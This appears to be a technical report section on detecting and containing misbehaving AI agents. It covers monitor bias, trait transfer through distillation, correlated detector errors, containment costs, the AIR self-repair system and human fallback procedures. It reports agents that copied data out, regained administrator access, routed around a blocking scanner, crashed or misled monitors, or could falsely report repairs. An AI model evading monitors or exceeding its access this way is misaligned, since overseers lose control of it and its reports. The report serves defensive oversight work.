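Shared errors matter most when one model judges another's work. Goel and colleagues gave 39 models 8,707 questions to answer in their own words, and nine judge models decided whether each answer was right without seeing the correct one. The judge Qwen2.5-72B accepted 71% of the answers from a much smaller Qwen model and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, even though the Llama model had scored higher on a multiple-choice version of the questions (51% against 41%). Across all nine judges, models more similar to the judge received higher scores, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy.

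Kim and colleagues point out that a judge model will mark another model's wrong answer as right if it would have given the same answer itself. This can happen without any loyalty to the other model. In an investigation, an AI analyst that would have misread a settings file in the same way as the agent may find nothing wrong with the agent's choice.

A judge may also favour its own answers for other reasons, but this self-preference is difficult to measure. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) points out that a judge may approve its own wrong answer simply because the question is hard. A fair test therefore compares how often a judge approves its own wrong answers with how often it approves those of an equally capable model.

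In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) had models judge selections instead of written answers to avoid differences in writing style. Self-preference disappeared when the judges didn't know whose selection they were scoring. However, labelling a selection as the judge's own raised its score, and labelling it as another's lowered it, whether or not the label was true. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) found that self-preference persisted in some tests of written answers and code, even after controls for familiarity. It was much stronger when the judge recognised the output as its own. An agent's trace contains a lot of the agent's own writing, so recognition could well affect an analyst that runs on the same model.

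The most direct evidence about monitors comes from *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026), which tested models on risky or incorrect actions from four sets of coding and tool-use tasks. The models more often failed to report an action when it appeared as their own previous turn in the conversation than when a user presented the same action in a new conversation. Telling the model that it had produced the action did not cause the bias by itself, which differs from what Chae and colleagues found for labels on selections.

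An operator that must use one model as agent and monitor can respond to both findings by starting a new session for the monitor, supplying the trace as a document and leaving out the agent's identity. It should also test the monitor on actions the model generated. Khullar and colleagues warn that developers often use fixed examples instead, which can make a monitor seem more reliable than it is.

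### Traits that pass through training data

Distillation can pass on traits that nobody can see in the training data. Cloud and colleagues first described this in *Subliminal Learning* (2025), and *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) gives the standard procedure. Researchers instruct one copy of a model to love cats and have it continue sequences of numbers. They remove anything that refers to cats, then fine-tune a fresh copy of the same model on 10,000 of the sequences. The fine-tuned copy names cats more often than before when asked about its favourite animal.

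Cloud and colleagues' proposed explanation is that if teacher and student begin with the same parameters, training the student to imitate the teacher's numbers also moves it towards the teacher in other respects. This fits with their failure to find the effect between models that began with different random parameters.

In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) found that a common starting point is not strictly necessary. They trained many students on number sequences and compared each with control students trained on numbers from an unbiased model. The table shows how often a student was more likely than every control to name the target animal, and how large the increase in probability was in those cases.

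| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median increase among them |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting parameters, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting parameters, same data order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Both different | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different architecture | 14% | 2.5 points |

The medians leave out the students that did not beat every control, so they overstate the typical effect between different models. Still, far more students beat every control than would be expected by chance. A trait passed reliably and strongly within one model, but only occasionally and weakly between models.

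Filtering the data more carefully may not help. Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's sequences with random numbers that kept only the frequency of each number. Students in one family of small models still acquired 40% to 92% of the original effect, though those in another acquired only 5% to 36%. A reviewer could read every sequence and find nothing to remove. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) describes research suggesting that ordinary prose carries such effects between unrelated models even better.

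The cause is still in dispute. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes the effect to LoRA, a fine-tuning method that trains a small add-on instead of the whole model. But Tang and colleagues also produced the effect by training all of a model's parameters.

These experiments show that clean-looking training data is weak evidence that a distilled monitor is free of its teacher's faults. They mainly concern harmless preferences, such as favourite animals and colours, so they don't show that a tendency to overlook misconduct passes to a student in the same way. A company that has distilled its monitor from a model that later fails needs to test the monitor itself. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that a student can acquire a related trait instead of the teacher's own, so those tests should cover more than the known fault.

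### When a related tool is the better choice

An unrelated tool is more likely to make errors that differ from those of the model it investigates. But a related model may be better at following that model's reasoning, including its abbreviations and habits, although there is little direct evidence for this. Restarting a session to test an agent's choice requires the same model. The danger is that a related model may be too sympathetic to the agent, which worried Wijk and colleagues when Sol read the agents' traces.

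A related tool may also simply be better at the job. When two tools have different miss rates, p and q, the formula becomes:

P(both miss) = p × q + r × √(p × (1 − p) × q × (1 − q))

Suppose a company's current detector misses 10% of incidents and the company wants to add another:

| Second tool | Its own miss rate | Correlation | Both miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong, related | 5% | 0.5 | 3.8% |
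| Weak, unrelated | 40% | 0 | 4.0% |
| Average, from another maker | 10% | 0.3 | 3.7% |
| Strong, unrelated | 5% | 0 | 0.5% |

The strong related tool does slightly better than the weak unrelated one, even though the weak one's errors are independent. The weak tool would have to miss less than about 38% of incidents to do better. The share of incidents that both tools miss can never exceed the share that the better one misses alone, so a related tool that misses 3% would beat the weak tool at any correlation. A strong tool with independent errors is by far the best choice, but the evidence on shared mistakes suggests that such tools are hard to find.

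Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found a similar pattern in real judges. They asked models which of two answers was better, using a general test and a dataset of safe and unsafe answers:

| Judges | Mean accuracy, general test | Error correlation, general test | Majority accuracy, general test | Majority accuracy, safety data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five small open-weight models | 66% | 0.20 | 70.5% | 69.0% |
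| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 92% | 0.56 | 93.3% | 68.0% |
| Six leading models and the five small ones | 78% | 0.19 | 91.5% | 71.3% |

On the general test, the three strong judges shared many more of their errors than the small models did, but they were so much more accurate that this hardly mattered. Their majority vote was only slightly more accurate than their individual average. On the safety data, they lost most of their advantage, and the mixed group did best. Its lead over the three strong judges was only about ten of the 300 pairs, which could be chance, but the reversal is a good reason to measure a tool's accuracy on actual incidents before relying on its general reputation.

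To express the value of extra judges, Hossain and colleagues use a standard formula for the number of independent judges that n correlated ones are worth:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

Ten judges built from five small models had an average correlation of 0.21 and provided about as much evidence as 3.5 independent judges. The three strong judges provided about as much as 1.4 independent judges. These figures don't measure how accurate the majority vote is.

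A majority vote among several models can be less accurate than the best model alone. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3% of questions correctly, while the best single model answered 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but there was no way to tell from the vote which one. When models disagree, an operator might do better to send the case to a person than to accept the majority answer.

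The federal advice to cross-check key facts with an unrelated model is still sensible, because checking a few facts takes little effort. Giving the second tool different evidence may help more. Anthropic's staff and its monitors shared no lineage, yet both relied too heavily on what Claude had written about being in a simulation.

### Establishing a model's lineage

An operator can start by asking the vendor which base model a tool uses, which models it learned from, and whether the vendor will announce any change. The answers may surprise the operator, because the vendor of a security product may rent the underlying model from another company.

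If both models are open-weight, the operator can compare their parameters directly. A fine-tuned model's parameters are usually close to those of its base model, while the parameters of independently trained models are not close to each other. Nobody outside the developer can make this comparison for a closed model.

Distillation is harder to detect because the student learns from the teacher's outputs and need not share its parameters or even its architecture. A developer may have commercial or legal reasons not to disclose that it used a competitor's outputs. It may also not know that it did, since model-written text is now common on the web. A vendor's failure to mention a teacher is therefore weak evidence that there wasn't one.

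Shared mistakes are a better clue that two models are related. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X V3 got about 3,100 of the same questions wrong, and Kim and colleagues found that the two models gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of them. The models differed on only about four, while an average pair would have differed on about 1,200. The researchers knew of no publicly stated direct relationship between the two. The agreement strongly suggests some connection, but it can't show whether one model learned from the other, both had a common ancestor, or the similarity arose in some other way.

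An operator using this test should choose questions with several plausible wrong answers and compare the result with those from unrelated pairs of models with similar accuracy. Otherwise, two accurate models may seem related merely because both are accurate. A normal result doesn't prove that the models are unrelated. For example, a student model might have learned only about malware from its teacher, and a general knowledge test would hardly show that.

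### Measuring shared misses on past incidents

Lineage is only a rough guide to what an operator really wants to know, which is how often two tools miss the same incident. The direct way to find out is to run both on past incidents and count. Suppose a company has 200 incidents, each tool misses 20, and 11 of these are the same. Independence would predict only two shared misses. If c is the share of one tool's misses that the other also misses, then for tools with equal miss rates:

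r = (c − p) / (1 − p)

Here c is 11/20, or 55%, so r is 0.5. This estimate is uncertain because it depends on only 20 misses. The 95% confidence interval is about 32% to 77% for c and about 0.24 to 0.74 for r. A company with 20 incidents and two misses per tool would learn almost nothing about r and would need to add staged cases.

The past incidents must come from a source other than the two tools. If the company includes only incidents that at least one tool flagged, each tool will appear to catch everything the other misses. Reports from victims, network logs and random reviews of old traces can supply cases that both tools missed.

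A standard method for estimating how many incidents two tools both missed gives too low a number when the tools tend to miss the same incidents. It multiplies the number that only the first tool caught by the number that only the second caught, then divides by the number that both caught. This works only if the tools err independently. Suppose there were 1,000 incidents, each tool missed 10%, and the correlation between their misses (r) was 0.5. Both tools would catch 855, each alone would catch 45, and both would miss 55. The method would estimate 45 × 45 / 855, or about two missed incidents.

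The correlation can mislead when one tool is much better than the other. If the current detector misses 10% of incidents and a new one misses 1%, r can't exceed about 0.30, even if the current detector also misses every incident that the new one does. In that case the current detector adds nothing to the new one, although 0.30 sounds low. Bhardwaj and colleagues show that several common measures of dependence have this problem, and that it can reverse a comparison between two pairs of agents. An operator should therefore always report the number of incidents that both tools missed.

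It should also list the shared misses by type. Hossain and colleagues found that when errors were concentrated in a small group of judges, the average correlation could fall even as the majority became less reliable. Two detectors might similarly have a modest overall correlation yet both miss nearly every case in which an agent claims to be in a simulation.

Measured correlations help predict later results, at least on similar cases. Li and Hai estimated them from half of their test items and used them to predict the losses of committees on the other half. The predictions explained about 97% of the variation, compared with 84% when the researchers assumed independence. Knowing the correlations was less useful for choosing how many votes to require. Accounting for how serious each kind of error is produced about 82% of the improvement over a simple majority, and accounting for correlation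 produced the rest. An operator with little time should therefore first decide how much worse a missed incident is than a false alarm.

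## Automated containment and the cost of stopping the wrong thing

The harm of a false alarm, relative to that of a missed incident, depends on what the alarm triggers. A false alarm that only alerts a reviewer wastes a few minutes, but a response agent that acts on a false alarm can shut off a service customers depend on.

### From blocking one action to withdrawing a model

The company whose agent copied a customer table to an outside storage service could contain the agent in six ways, listed from mildest to most severe. The speeds are rough estimates for an operator that has prepared.

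| Action | Speed | Can the operator undo it? | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block one action | Up to a few seconds | Yes, by letting the agent try again | Other routes to the same goal |
| Pause the agent | Seconds | Usually, if the operator has saved its state | Scheduled jobs, programs it has started, other agents |
| Revoke credentials | Seconds to an hour or more | Yes, by issuing new ones | Copied credentials that nobody knows about |
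| Cut the network | Seconds to minutes | Yes, though interrupted work may fail | Activity on outside services |
| Roll back changes | Minutes to days | Often not fully | Data that has already left |
| Withdraw a model | Minutes to days | Yes, but every user loses it meanwhile | Forgotten copies and related models |

Blocking the upload would have kept the table inside the company and let the agent keep removing duplicates. If a block is a mistake, the agent loses only one step. But the agent still has the same goal and may find another way to reach it, as OpenAI's long-running model did after a scanner stopped its first attempt.

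Pausing the agent stops it from choosing new actions, but programs it has already started can keep running. If it had scheduled a nightly copy of the table, the copies would continue. Stopping a job halfway can also do damage, for example by leaving orders that point to customer records the agent has just deleted. In an abstract in NIST's workshop programme, an incident responder at Amazon Web Services (AWS) gives examples of difficult containment decisions. They include killing an agent mid-workflow and isolating a knowledge base, a store of documents that a model searches before answering, while other systems depend on it.

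Revoking an agent's credentials removes its access wherever it is running, without needing its cooperation. Rob T. Lee of SANS makes the general point in TechTarget's *What CISOs should take from the Hugging Face-OpenAI incident*: "Guardrails are etiquette, and access control is law." But it is hard to know which credentials the agent holds. Saul (2026), who manages AWS's incident response team for customers, tells operators to list them before an incident, including service accounts and the tokens that let one service act for another. Some services also keep accepting a revoked temporary token until it expires.

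If several programs share a credential, revoking it stops them all. TechRadar's commentary recommends giving each agent its own short-lived credential with narrow permissions. This limits both what a rogue agent can do and what a mistaken revocation can break.

Cutting the network stops the upload at once, but it also stops all legitimate traffic and perhaps the investigators' own tools. It doesn't remove the copy already on the storage service. A rollback can restore records the agent deleted but can't retrieve data that has left the company. It also erases other people's work since the last backup and restores any hidden way back in that the agent set up before that backup.

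After an incident during training, the operator may also have to restore an earlier version of the model. According to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, the federal practices call for recovery procedures that neither reinforce the unwanted behaviour nor make it harder to detect. For example, a model penalised in training only when a monitor caught it might learn to avoid the monitor and keep misbehaving.

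Withdrawing a model stops every task that uses it, including harmless ones, and works only if the operator knows everywhere the model is running. In July, OpenAI found another version of its research model still running after reporting that it had shut down the whole family.

### Why isolating one machine may not contain an agent

Responders to an ordinary break-in often start by disconnecting the infected computer. This may not be enough to contain an AI agent, according to NIST Internal Report 8621, which summarises the agency's May 2026 workshop on AI incidents. ExecutiveGov reports that participants saw a problem with isolating a single host, because an agent can use several tools and connected services.

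Suppose an agent runs its commands on one server, has started a job on a cloud service and has given a password to another agent. Disconnecting the server leaves the cloud job running and the other agent with the password. It may not stop the original agent either, because the model that makes its decisions usually runs on different computers and may still be able to use its other tools.

The NIST report identifies "authorization-scoped containment" as an area that needs more work. The term means containing everything an agent has permission to use, rather than just one machine. In the example, a responder would disable the agent's identity on the server and the cloud service at the same time, change the shared password and pause the other agent. The operator can do this only if it has kept good records of its agents, their identities and the outside services they depend on. It may also need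 a vendor's help, since vendors sometimes control what is needed to fix the problem.

The report summarises discussions among over 400 workshop participants, so it is better evidence of a problem than of any solution. MeriTalk notes that NIST has set no deadlines for the guidance it plans to write.

The federal practices published in October go further on response and include revoking any credentials that the agent accessed, pausing similar agents and removing hidden routes back in. But the TechRadar commentary points out that the practices' list of layers to monitor (the model, the software around it, the host machine and the network) omits identities and access tokens, which a deployed agent uses for most of its work. An operator that doesn't monitor them will have trouble knowing what to revoke.

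In the July incident, agents running a second OpenAI model regained administrator access using material that earlier agents had left behind.

Even a good containment tool may fail on a few agents. If a pause worked on 99% of the roughly 700 agents in the attack on Hugging Face, about seven would keep running. An operator should therefore check the logs of the systems the agents were using for further activity, and not rely on the tool's report that it has paused them.

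### How many actions an agent takes before it stops

The delay between an agent's first harmful action and the moment it stops has three parts: detecting the activity, deciding what to do and carrying out the decision. If the agent acts at a steady rate:

actions before the stop = action rate × (detection time + decision time + execution time)

Hugging Face's reconstruction contains 17,613 actions over about 108 hours, an average of 163 an hour. At that rate, each minute of delay allows about three actions. The true numbers are probably higher because investigators could count only the actions they recovered.

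The agents also acted much faster than average at times. On 11 July, the busiest day, they took 7,677 actions, or 320 an hour. If half of those fell within two hours, the rate in that period was about 1,900 an hour, nearly 12 times the average for the whole campaign. An operator that planned its response around the average would badly underestimate how much the agents could do before it stopped them.

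A faster containment tool shortens only part of the time it takes to contain an incident. In Help Net Security's *ARTEX, Cairn and friends*, Florian Roth of the security company Nextron Systems says that an alert can arrive in seconds but the decision to take a production system offline can take an hour. If detection takes 10 seconds and execution 20, that hour accounts for over 99% of the delay, and a tool that executed the decision instantly would save only 20 seconds. A response agent that also made the decision would remove nearly all of the delay.

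On 27 June, OpenAI staff saw no need to stop the evaluation, and the final containment began 23 days later. An automated shutdown would have helped only if someone had set it to act on the kind of alert that staff dismissed.

Execution can also be slow when there are many agents. A tool that paused 10 agents a minute would need 70 minutes to pause 700. The action rate would fall as the tool paused more agents, so they would take about half as many actions as the formula gives for that period, or about 190 at the average rate on 11 July. One command that stopped the whole evaluation would prevent most of those actions.

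The formula counts actions without weighting them by harm. Listing the files on a server 300 times may do less damage than copying one administrator's password. Stopping an agent is most valuable before it does the main damage, but an operator usually can't tell in advance when that will be.

### When a stop is worth its cost

An operator can decide when a response agent should act without approval by comparing two expected costs. Let p be the probability that an alarm is real, C the cost of stopping harmless work and L the loss that a stop would prevent in a real incident. Stopping has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C, because the stop is a mistake only if the alarm is false. Letting the agent continue has an expected cost of p × L. Stopping is cheaper when p × L is greater than (1 − p) × C, which is the same as:

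p > C / (C + L)

If a wrongful stop costs $50,000 and a timely one prevents a loss of $2 million, the operator should stop the agent whenever the probability of a real incident exceeds about 2.4% (50,000 / 2,050,000). This holds even if the alarm is very likely false.

This follows from the difference in costs. The detector in the earlier example raised 109 alarms a week, of which nine were real, for a precision of about 8%. Stopping the agent at every alarm would prevent $18 million in losses a week and cost $5 million in wrongful stops. It would also interrupt harmless work 100 times a week, and staff might well switch the tool off, which the formula doesn't account for.

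A threshold this low requires accurate probabilities. Suppose a monitor assigns a 5% probability to each of 100 alarms, but only one is real. Stopping all 100 agents would cost $4.95 million and prevent a loss of only $2 million. If the monitor instead assigns each alarm 1% when the true figure is 5%, the operator would let all 100 agents continue and lose $10 million to five real incidents, when stopping them all would have cost $4.75 million.

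Probabilities this small are hard to check. An operator would need several hundred investigated alarms to distinguish 1% from 5% with much confidence, and a new model could change the true figure before the operator had collected them. A language model's score of "5 out of 100" is a probability only if someone has compared such scores with actual outcomes.

People may also disagree about L. The threshold is 20% if a stop prevents a loss of $200,000, but only 0.25% if it prevents a loss of $20 million. If an alarm has a 10% chance of being real, a manager who estimates the loss at $200,000 would let the agent continue, while one who estimates it at $20 million would stop it. Better detectors won't settle this disagreement, because it is about how much to value things like customers' privacy and another company's security.

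L is the loss that a stop would still prevent, which can be much smaller than the total damage. If the agent has already uploaded the whole customer table, cutting the network may prevent very little further loss, so the operator has to re-estimate L as the incident develops.

The harm from a wrongful stop is uncertain too. SC Media's *AI agents need boundaries they can’t override* reports that the July incident took OpenAI a lot of engineering work, delayed research and put its largest planned training run of that kind on hold. That incident was real, but a false alarm that halted the same work for as long would have had many of the same effects.

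The same comparison can help an operator choose between a mild action and a severe one. Suppose an uncontained incident would cost $2 million:

| Action | Cost if the alarm is false | Share of the loss it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Pause the agent | $2,000 | 60% |
| Cut the network | $50,000 | 95% |

Pausing the agent prevents $1.2 million of the loss, so it is worth doing once the probability that the alarm is real exceeds about 0.2%. Cutting the network prevents another $700,000 but costs another $48,000 if the alarm is false, so it becomes the better choice when the probability exceeds 48,000 / 748,000, or about 6.4%. Between those two figures, the operator should pause the agent and leave the network alone, which is impossible with a response agent that can only shut everything down.

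### AIR, a test of automated response

*AIR* (Xiao, Sun and Chen, 2026) tested a system that lets an agent detect and repair harm it has caused. Developers write rules in plain English, each with a trigger that names a tool, a check that describes an incident, and a remedy that lists what to do about it. In one example, the trigger is running Python code, and the check is whether a sensitive file is now in an unprotected folder. The remedy is to delete the copy and confirm that no other sensitive files are exposed.

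After each step, AIR selects the rules whose trigger matches the tool the agent just used. The agent then inspects its environment and decides whether any of the rules' checks describes what happened. If one does, the agent carries out the remedy and abandons its original task. It also writes a new rule, called a guardrail, to block similar plans in future. In the Python example, the guardrail blocks plans to copy files from system folders into a user's folders.

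The researchers tested AIR on an agent that writes and runs code, an agent that does household tasks in a simulation, and an agent that operates a web browser. All three used GPT-5. The tasks were risky by design, such as putting a fork in a microwave or opening a phishing email. Tasks that the agent refused or failed to carry out did not count as incidents. The researchers judged by hand whether an incident had happened and whether the response had worked. Added up across all the risk categories, the results were:

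| Agent | Incidents | Detected | Repaired | Guardrail would prevent a repeat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 567 | 542 (96%) | 122 of 122 where repair was possible | 535 (94%) |
| Household simulation | 143 | 143 (100%) | 134 (94%) | 138 (97%) |
| Web browser | 47 | 44 (94%) | 43 (91%) | 43 (91%) |

The code agent's perfect repair score covers only seven of the 25 risk categories. The researchers did not score repairs in the other 18, which included posting sensitive files online and deleting them. AIR acts after a step has finished, so it is poorly suited to steps that can cause permanent harm on their own. A check that blocks such steps before they run would be more useful.

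AIR missed 11 of 30 incidents in one category of programming bug. Xiao and colleagues say this is because the agent often didn't produce the bug. But they had defined those 30 as tasks in which an incident occurred, so either the count of incidents is too high or AIR did miss some.

Checking for an incident and repairing it took an average of 17 seconds for the code agent, 31 for the household agent and 38 for the browser agent. Writing a guardrail took another 36 to 94 seconds, but the harm had already stopped by then. The checks also made safe household and browser tasks take about 40% longer. This delay affects every task, while wrongful stops happen only after a false alarm.

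When the researchers removed the written remedies and left the household agent to work out its own response, its success rate fell from 92% to 81%. The browser agent's rate fell from 98% to 77%, though the 98% seems to count only detected incidents. AIR repaired 91% of all 47 incidents, so the browser agent's real drop may be smaller.

GPT-5 could also write the rules, but detection fell to 85% for the code agent and 89% for the browser agent. Some rules contained impossible remedies, such as restoring a deleted file. Xiao and colleagues conclude that people need to check and correct such rules.

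To test the guardrails, the researchers ran sets of 50 or 100 tasks three times, adding or improving guardrails after each incident. The code agent's incidents fell from 54 in the first round to 6 in the second and none in the third, with only nine guardrails, so each guardrail must have covered several tasks. But the agent was repeating the same tasks each round. The researchers also counted only incidents, so a guardrail that blocked all useful work would have scored just as well.

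AIR raised no false alarms on 50 safe household tasks and 35 safe browser tasks, but the browser agent finished only eight of its 35. The AIR paper does not report a false-alarm test for the code agent. With no false alarms in 85 tasks, the actual false positive rate could still be about 3.5%. At that rate, if one task in 1,000 were a real incident, only about 2.7% of AIR's alarms would be real, barely above the 2.4% threshold in the earlier example. These tests are too small to show that AIR would be worth using without approval.

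The most important limitation for control incidents is that the suspected agent does the checking and the repair. The agents in these tests had no reason to resist, but an agent that had deliberately broken its limits might decide that nothing was wrong, or report a repair it hadn't made. Even an honest agent could misjudge its action for the same reason it took that action. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that AIR depends on the quality of the agent's reasoning, and suggest sending uncertain cases to a person or another system.

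The tests also involved one agent at a time and kinds of harm that the rule writers knew in advance. They did not include copied credentials or agents working together. AIR is therefore promising for ordinary accidents that an agent causes and can repair, but the tests provide little evidence about how to contain an attack like the one in July.

### The CrowdStrike outage

On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update to Falcon, its software for detecting attacks. Falcon runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system, where one error can crash the whole computer. The update relied on 21 input values, but the program supplied only 20, so Falcon tried to read memory it should not have accessed. CrowdStrike's automatic checker also had a fault and had approved the update. Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million Windows devices were affected, and airlines, hospitals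 and banks lost services.

CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes. By then, many of the affected computers were crashing every time they started, so they could not download the correction. Staff had to start them in a special mode and delete the faulty file by hand. CrowdStrike reported on 29 July, ten days later, that about 99% of its Windows installations were back online. Being able to cancel an automated command doesn't make its effects reversible if the command has disabled the systems that would receive the cancellation.

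In the Falcon outage, a defensive tool with deep access to many machines caused a failure larger than most of the attacks it was meant to stop. The outage was not an example of wrongful containment, because Falcon had not mistaken harmless activity for an attack and no AI agent made the decision. But a response agent that could revoke any credential or disconnect any server in a company would have similar power.

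Rare disasters of this kind also raise the average cost of a wrongful stop, C. Suppose a typical wrongful stop costs $50,000, but one in 1,000 causes an outage costing $100 million. The outages add an average of $100,000 to each wrongful stop, so C is $150,000 and the threshold rises from 2.4% to 7%. An operator that estimated C from its first few dozen false alarms would probably not have seen an outage and would set the threshold too low.

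CrowdStrike responded by committing to release such updates in stages. If it had sent the faulty update to 1% of the 8.5 million computers first and waited for the results, about 85,000 would have crashed. A response agent can't wait an hour between stages during an attack, but an operator can limit how much the agent may shut down without approval. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) lists "circuit breakers" among the controls for failures that spread through a network of agents. A circuit breaker could also apply to the response agent, for example by requiring approval before it disconnects more than 5% of the company's servers in an hour. But a real attack on many servers would also reach the limit, and containment would then have to wait for approval.

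### Approval before or after the action

The main argument for acting without approval is speed. Help Net Security reports that attackers now use groups of AI agents that can enter a system and steal data within minutes, which leaves no time for people to respond on their own. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, lists approval chains that still require human sign-off among the hardest gaps for defenders to close. This evidence comes from attackers who chose speed over stealth. An agent that goes wrong during ordinary work may be much slower, and the July campaign lasted for days.

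Human approval helps because a person can find out things the tool doesn't know, such as whether a colleague asked for the suspicious copy. This is valuable when a stop would be disruptive or hard to reverse. Requiring approval for every action would waste people's time on decisions that hardly need it.

An operator can get much of the benefit of both by pausing the agent immediately and then asking a person whether to let it continue. Let c be the cost of a pause for each minute that it interrupts harmless work, and d the loss for each minute that a real incident continues. If a review takes t minutes, pausing first has an expected cost of (1 − p) × c × t, and reviewing first has an expected cost of p × d × t. The time appears in both, so it cancels out, and pausing first is better when:

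p > c / (c + d)

If pausing an agent costs $20 a minute and a real incident costs $2,000 a minute, pausing is worthwhile when the chance of a real incident is above about 1%, whether the review takes five minutes or five hours. This assumes that both costs grow steadily and that the agent can resume without lasting damage. Neither assumption holds for an agent halfway through a bank's overnight payments, where a short pause may be harmless but a long one could make the bank miss a deadline.

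Once the agent is paused and its credentials no longer work, waiting is much less dangerous. The operator can then take time to decide whether to roll back a database or withdraw a model, the actions that do the most damage when they are wrong. Saul recommends preparing a decision tree for these choices in advance, based on what the operator can isolate without breaking production and the likely consequences of doing nothing.

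The approach depends on a pause that works whether or not the agent cooperates. SC Media's commentary distinguishes a policy an agent should follow from a control that prevents it from acting, and an emergency stop has to be a control.

Operators also have to decide what happens when the monitor fails. According to The Vanguard USA, the federal practices call for shutdown policies that cover monitor outages and tampering. If agents stop whenever their monitor is down, a monitor that works 99.9% of the time will halt them for about 43 minutes a month. If they keep running, any agent that can crash the monitor can work unobserved. For agents with access to dangerous tools or other companies' systems, preventing that is worth losing 43 minutes a month. For an agent that sorts a company's invoices, it might be reasonable to let the work continue and check the logs later.

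Attackers can also target a response agent. The federal practices advise operators to treat a monitored model's output as potentially containing an attack on the monitor. If a response agent reads the same output, hidden instructions in a log might cause it to revoke the investigators' credentials or shut down healthy servers. Pan and colleagues recommend restricting an agent's authority as though it were an untrusted service account, which suits response agents particularly well. The model could choose from a short list of permitted actions, while ordinary code checks the limits and carries out the choice. That list should not include revoking the credentials investigators need to stop the response agent.

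## When people must take over

A fallback procedure is a plan for people to investigate and contain an incident without the automated tool. The idea is older than language models. *IR-4 Incident Handling*, an entry in NIST's catalogue of security controls, lists falling back to manual mode and shutting the system down as ordinary responses to an incident. It is harder to know when to switch away from an AI tool, because one that has become unreliable usually keeps producing answers.

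### Triggers for the fallback

An operator should decide before an incident what will make staff stop relying on a tool. Seven situations justify it:

| Trigger | Reason |
|---|---|
| The tool is unavailable or refuses the work | Some of the evidence goes unread, often the most important part |
| The tool is closely related to the failed system | It may accept the same excuse or misread the same record |
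| The agent could have altered the logs | A correct analysis of false records gives a false account |
| The monitor has failed | Silence no longer suggests that nothing is happening |
| The case is unlike those in the tool's tests | The tool's measured error rates don't apply |
| Two tools disagree | At least one is wrong |
| The next step is irreversible or has legal effect | Nobody can undo a mistake, and someone has to answer for it |

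How much people have to do depends on why they are taking over. If the analyst model is unavailable, they have to do its whole job. If the agent may have altered the logs, the tool can keep reading them while a person compares the tool's timeline with records the agent couldn't reach. Before an irreversible step, such as erasing a server, a person may only need to check the two or three facts the decision depends on. The same goes for a step with legal consequences, such as telling another company that its agents caused a break-in. Steps like these need stronger evidence than a short automatic pause, which a small chance of a real incident can justify.

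Staff need observable triggers for taking over. At three in the morning, an engineer can't easily judge whether a case is "unusual", but she can check it against the list of incident types the tool was tested on. A failed monitor is hard to notice because a working one is also silent when nothing is wrong. The operator can send the monitor a harmless test case every minute and page someone if no alarm follows. If the agents stop after three consecutive missed alarms, an agent that disabled the monitor could work unobserved for up to about three minutes. Stopping after one missed alarm would reduce this to about a minute, but a brief network fault could then halt the agents.

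Disagreement between tools is a weaker trigger for calling in people when the tools are closely related. Two detectors that each miss 10% of real incidents disagree on 18% of them if their misses are independent, but on only 9% if their misses have a correlation of 0.5. With the related detectors, disagreement would bring people in half as often, even though both detectors would miss the same incident more than five times as often.

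### What people can do without AI

Without a language model, people can still stop the agents, preserve the evidence, read a sample of the records and call the people affected.

Staff should have a way to stop AI agents that is broad enough to use without a diagnosis. An engineer who can't tell which of 12 agents misbehaved can disable the account they all share. NIST, NSA and CISA advise operators to route agents' network access through a monitored gateway, which also lets staff cut off that access in one place. A broad stop interrupts harmless work, so staff need to rehearse it and learn what it breaks. *Incident Response Preparation for AI Systems* (Saul, 2026) warns that improvised containment can do more damage than the attacker. The decision trees it recommends therefore also name who has the authority to accept the harm each option does to the business.

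The Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group, advises responders in its *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025) to take forensic copies before containment and to contain an incident without destroying evidence. Copying first is risky while an agent is still active. Copying two terabytes at one gigabyte a second takes 33 minutes, and agents working at the average rate of the July campaign would take about 90 actions in that time. An operator who can freeze a machine with its memory intact can stop the agent and keep the evidence at the same time.

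Staff should preserve the tool calls that controls rejected as well as those that succeeded, because the rejected calls show what the agent tried to do. They should also practice collecting evidence, though practice can't recover a log that the operator never recorded. CISA's *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026), an alert about attackers who use AI agents, advises teams to rehearse collecting disk images and memory captures.

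People can't read every session, but they can estimate how common misconduct is from a random sample. Suppose the agents produced 6,000 sessions, and five people each read 12 of them in an hour. If 12 of the 60 sessions contain misconduct, the true share is probably between 11% and 32%. If none does, it is probably below 5%. If only one of the 6,000 sessions contains misconduct, the sample has just a 1% chance of including it. An ordinary text search for a stolen credential or an outside address can cover all 6,000 sessions in minutes, but it finds only what someone thought to look for.

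Calling affected parties warns them and can also produce evidence, as reportedly happened when OpenAI contacted Hugging Face in July. A phone call is safer than an email, since OpenAI's notice about the Medicare breach sat in an inbox for almost 36 hours. The call may also need to come before any public statement. Jack Nelson, head of information security at the software company Ivanti, told IT Brew that protecting customers can mean contacting the users of affected software first.

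### Stopping without understanding

People are too slow to follow agents in real time, and one person would have needed about 100 years to read the July traces. People therefore can't replace a language-model analyst in a large investigation. But stopping agents requires far less knowledge than explaining what they did.

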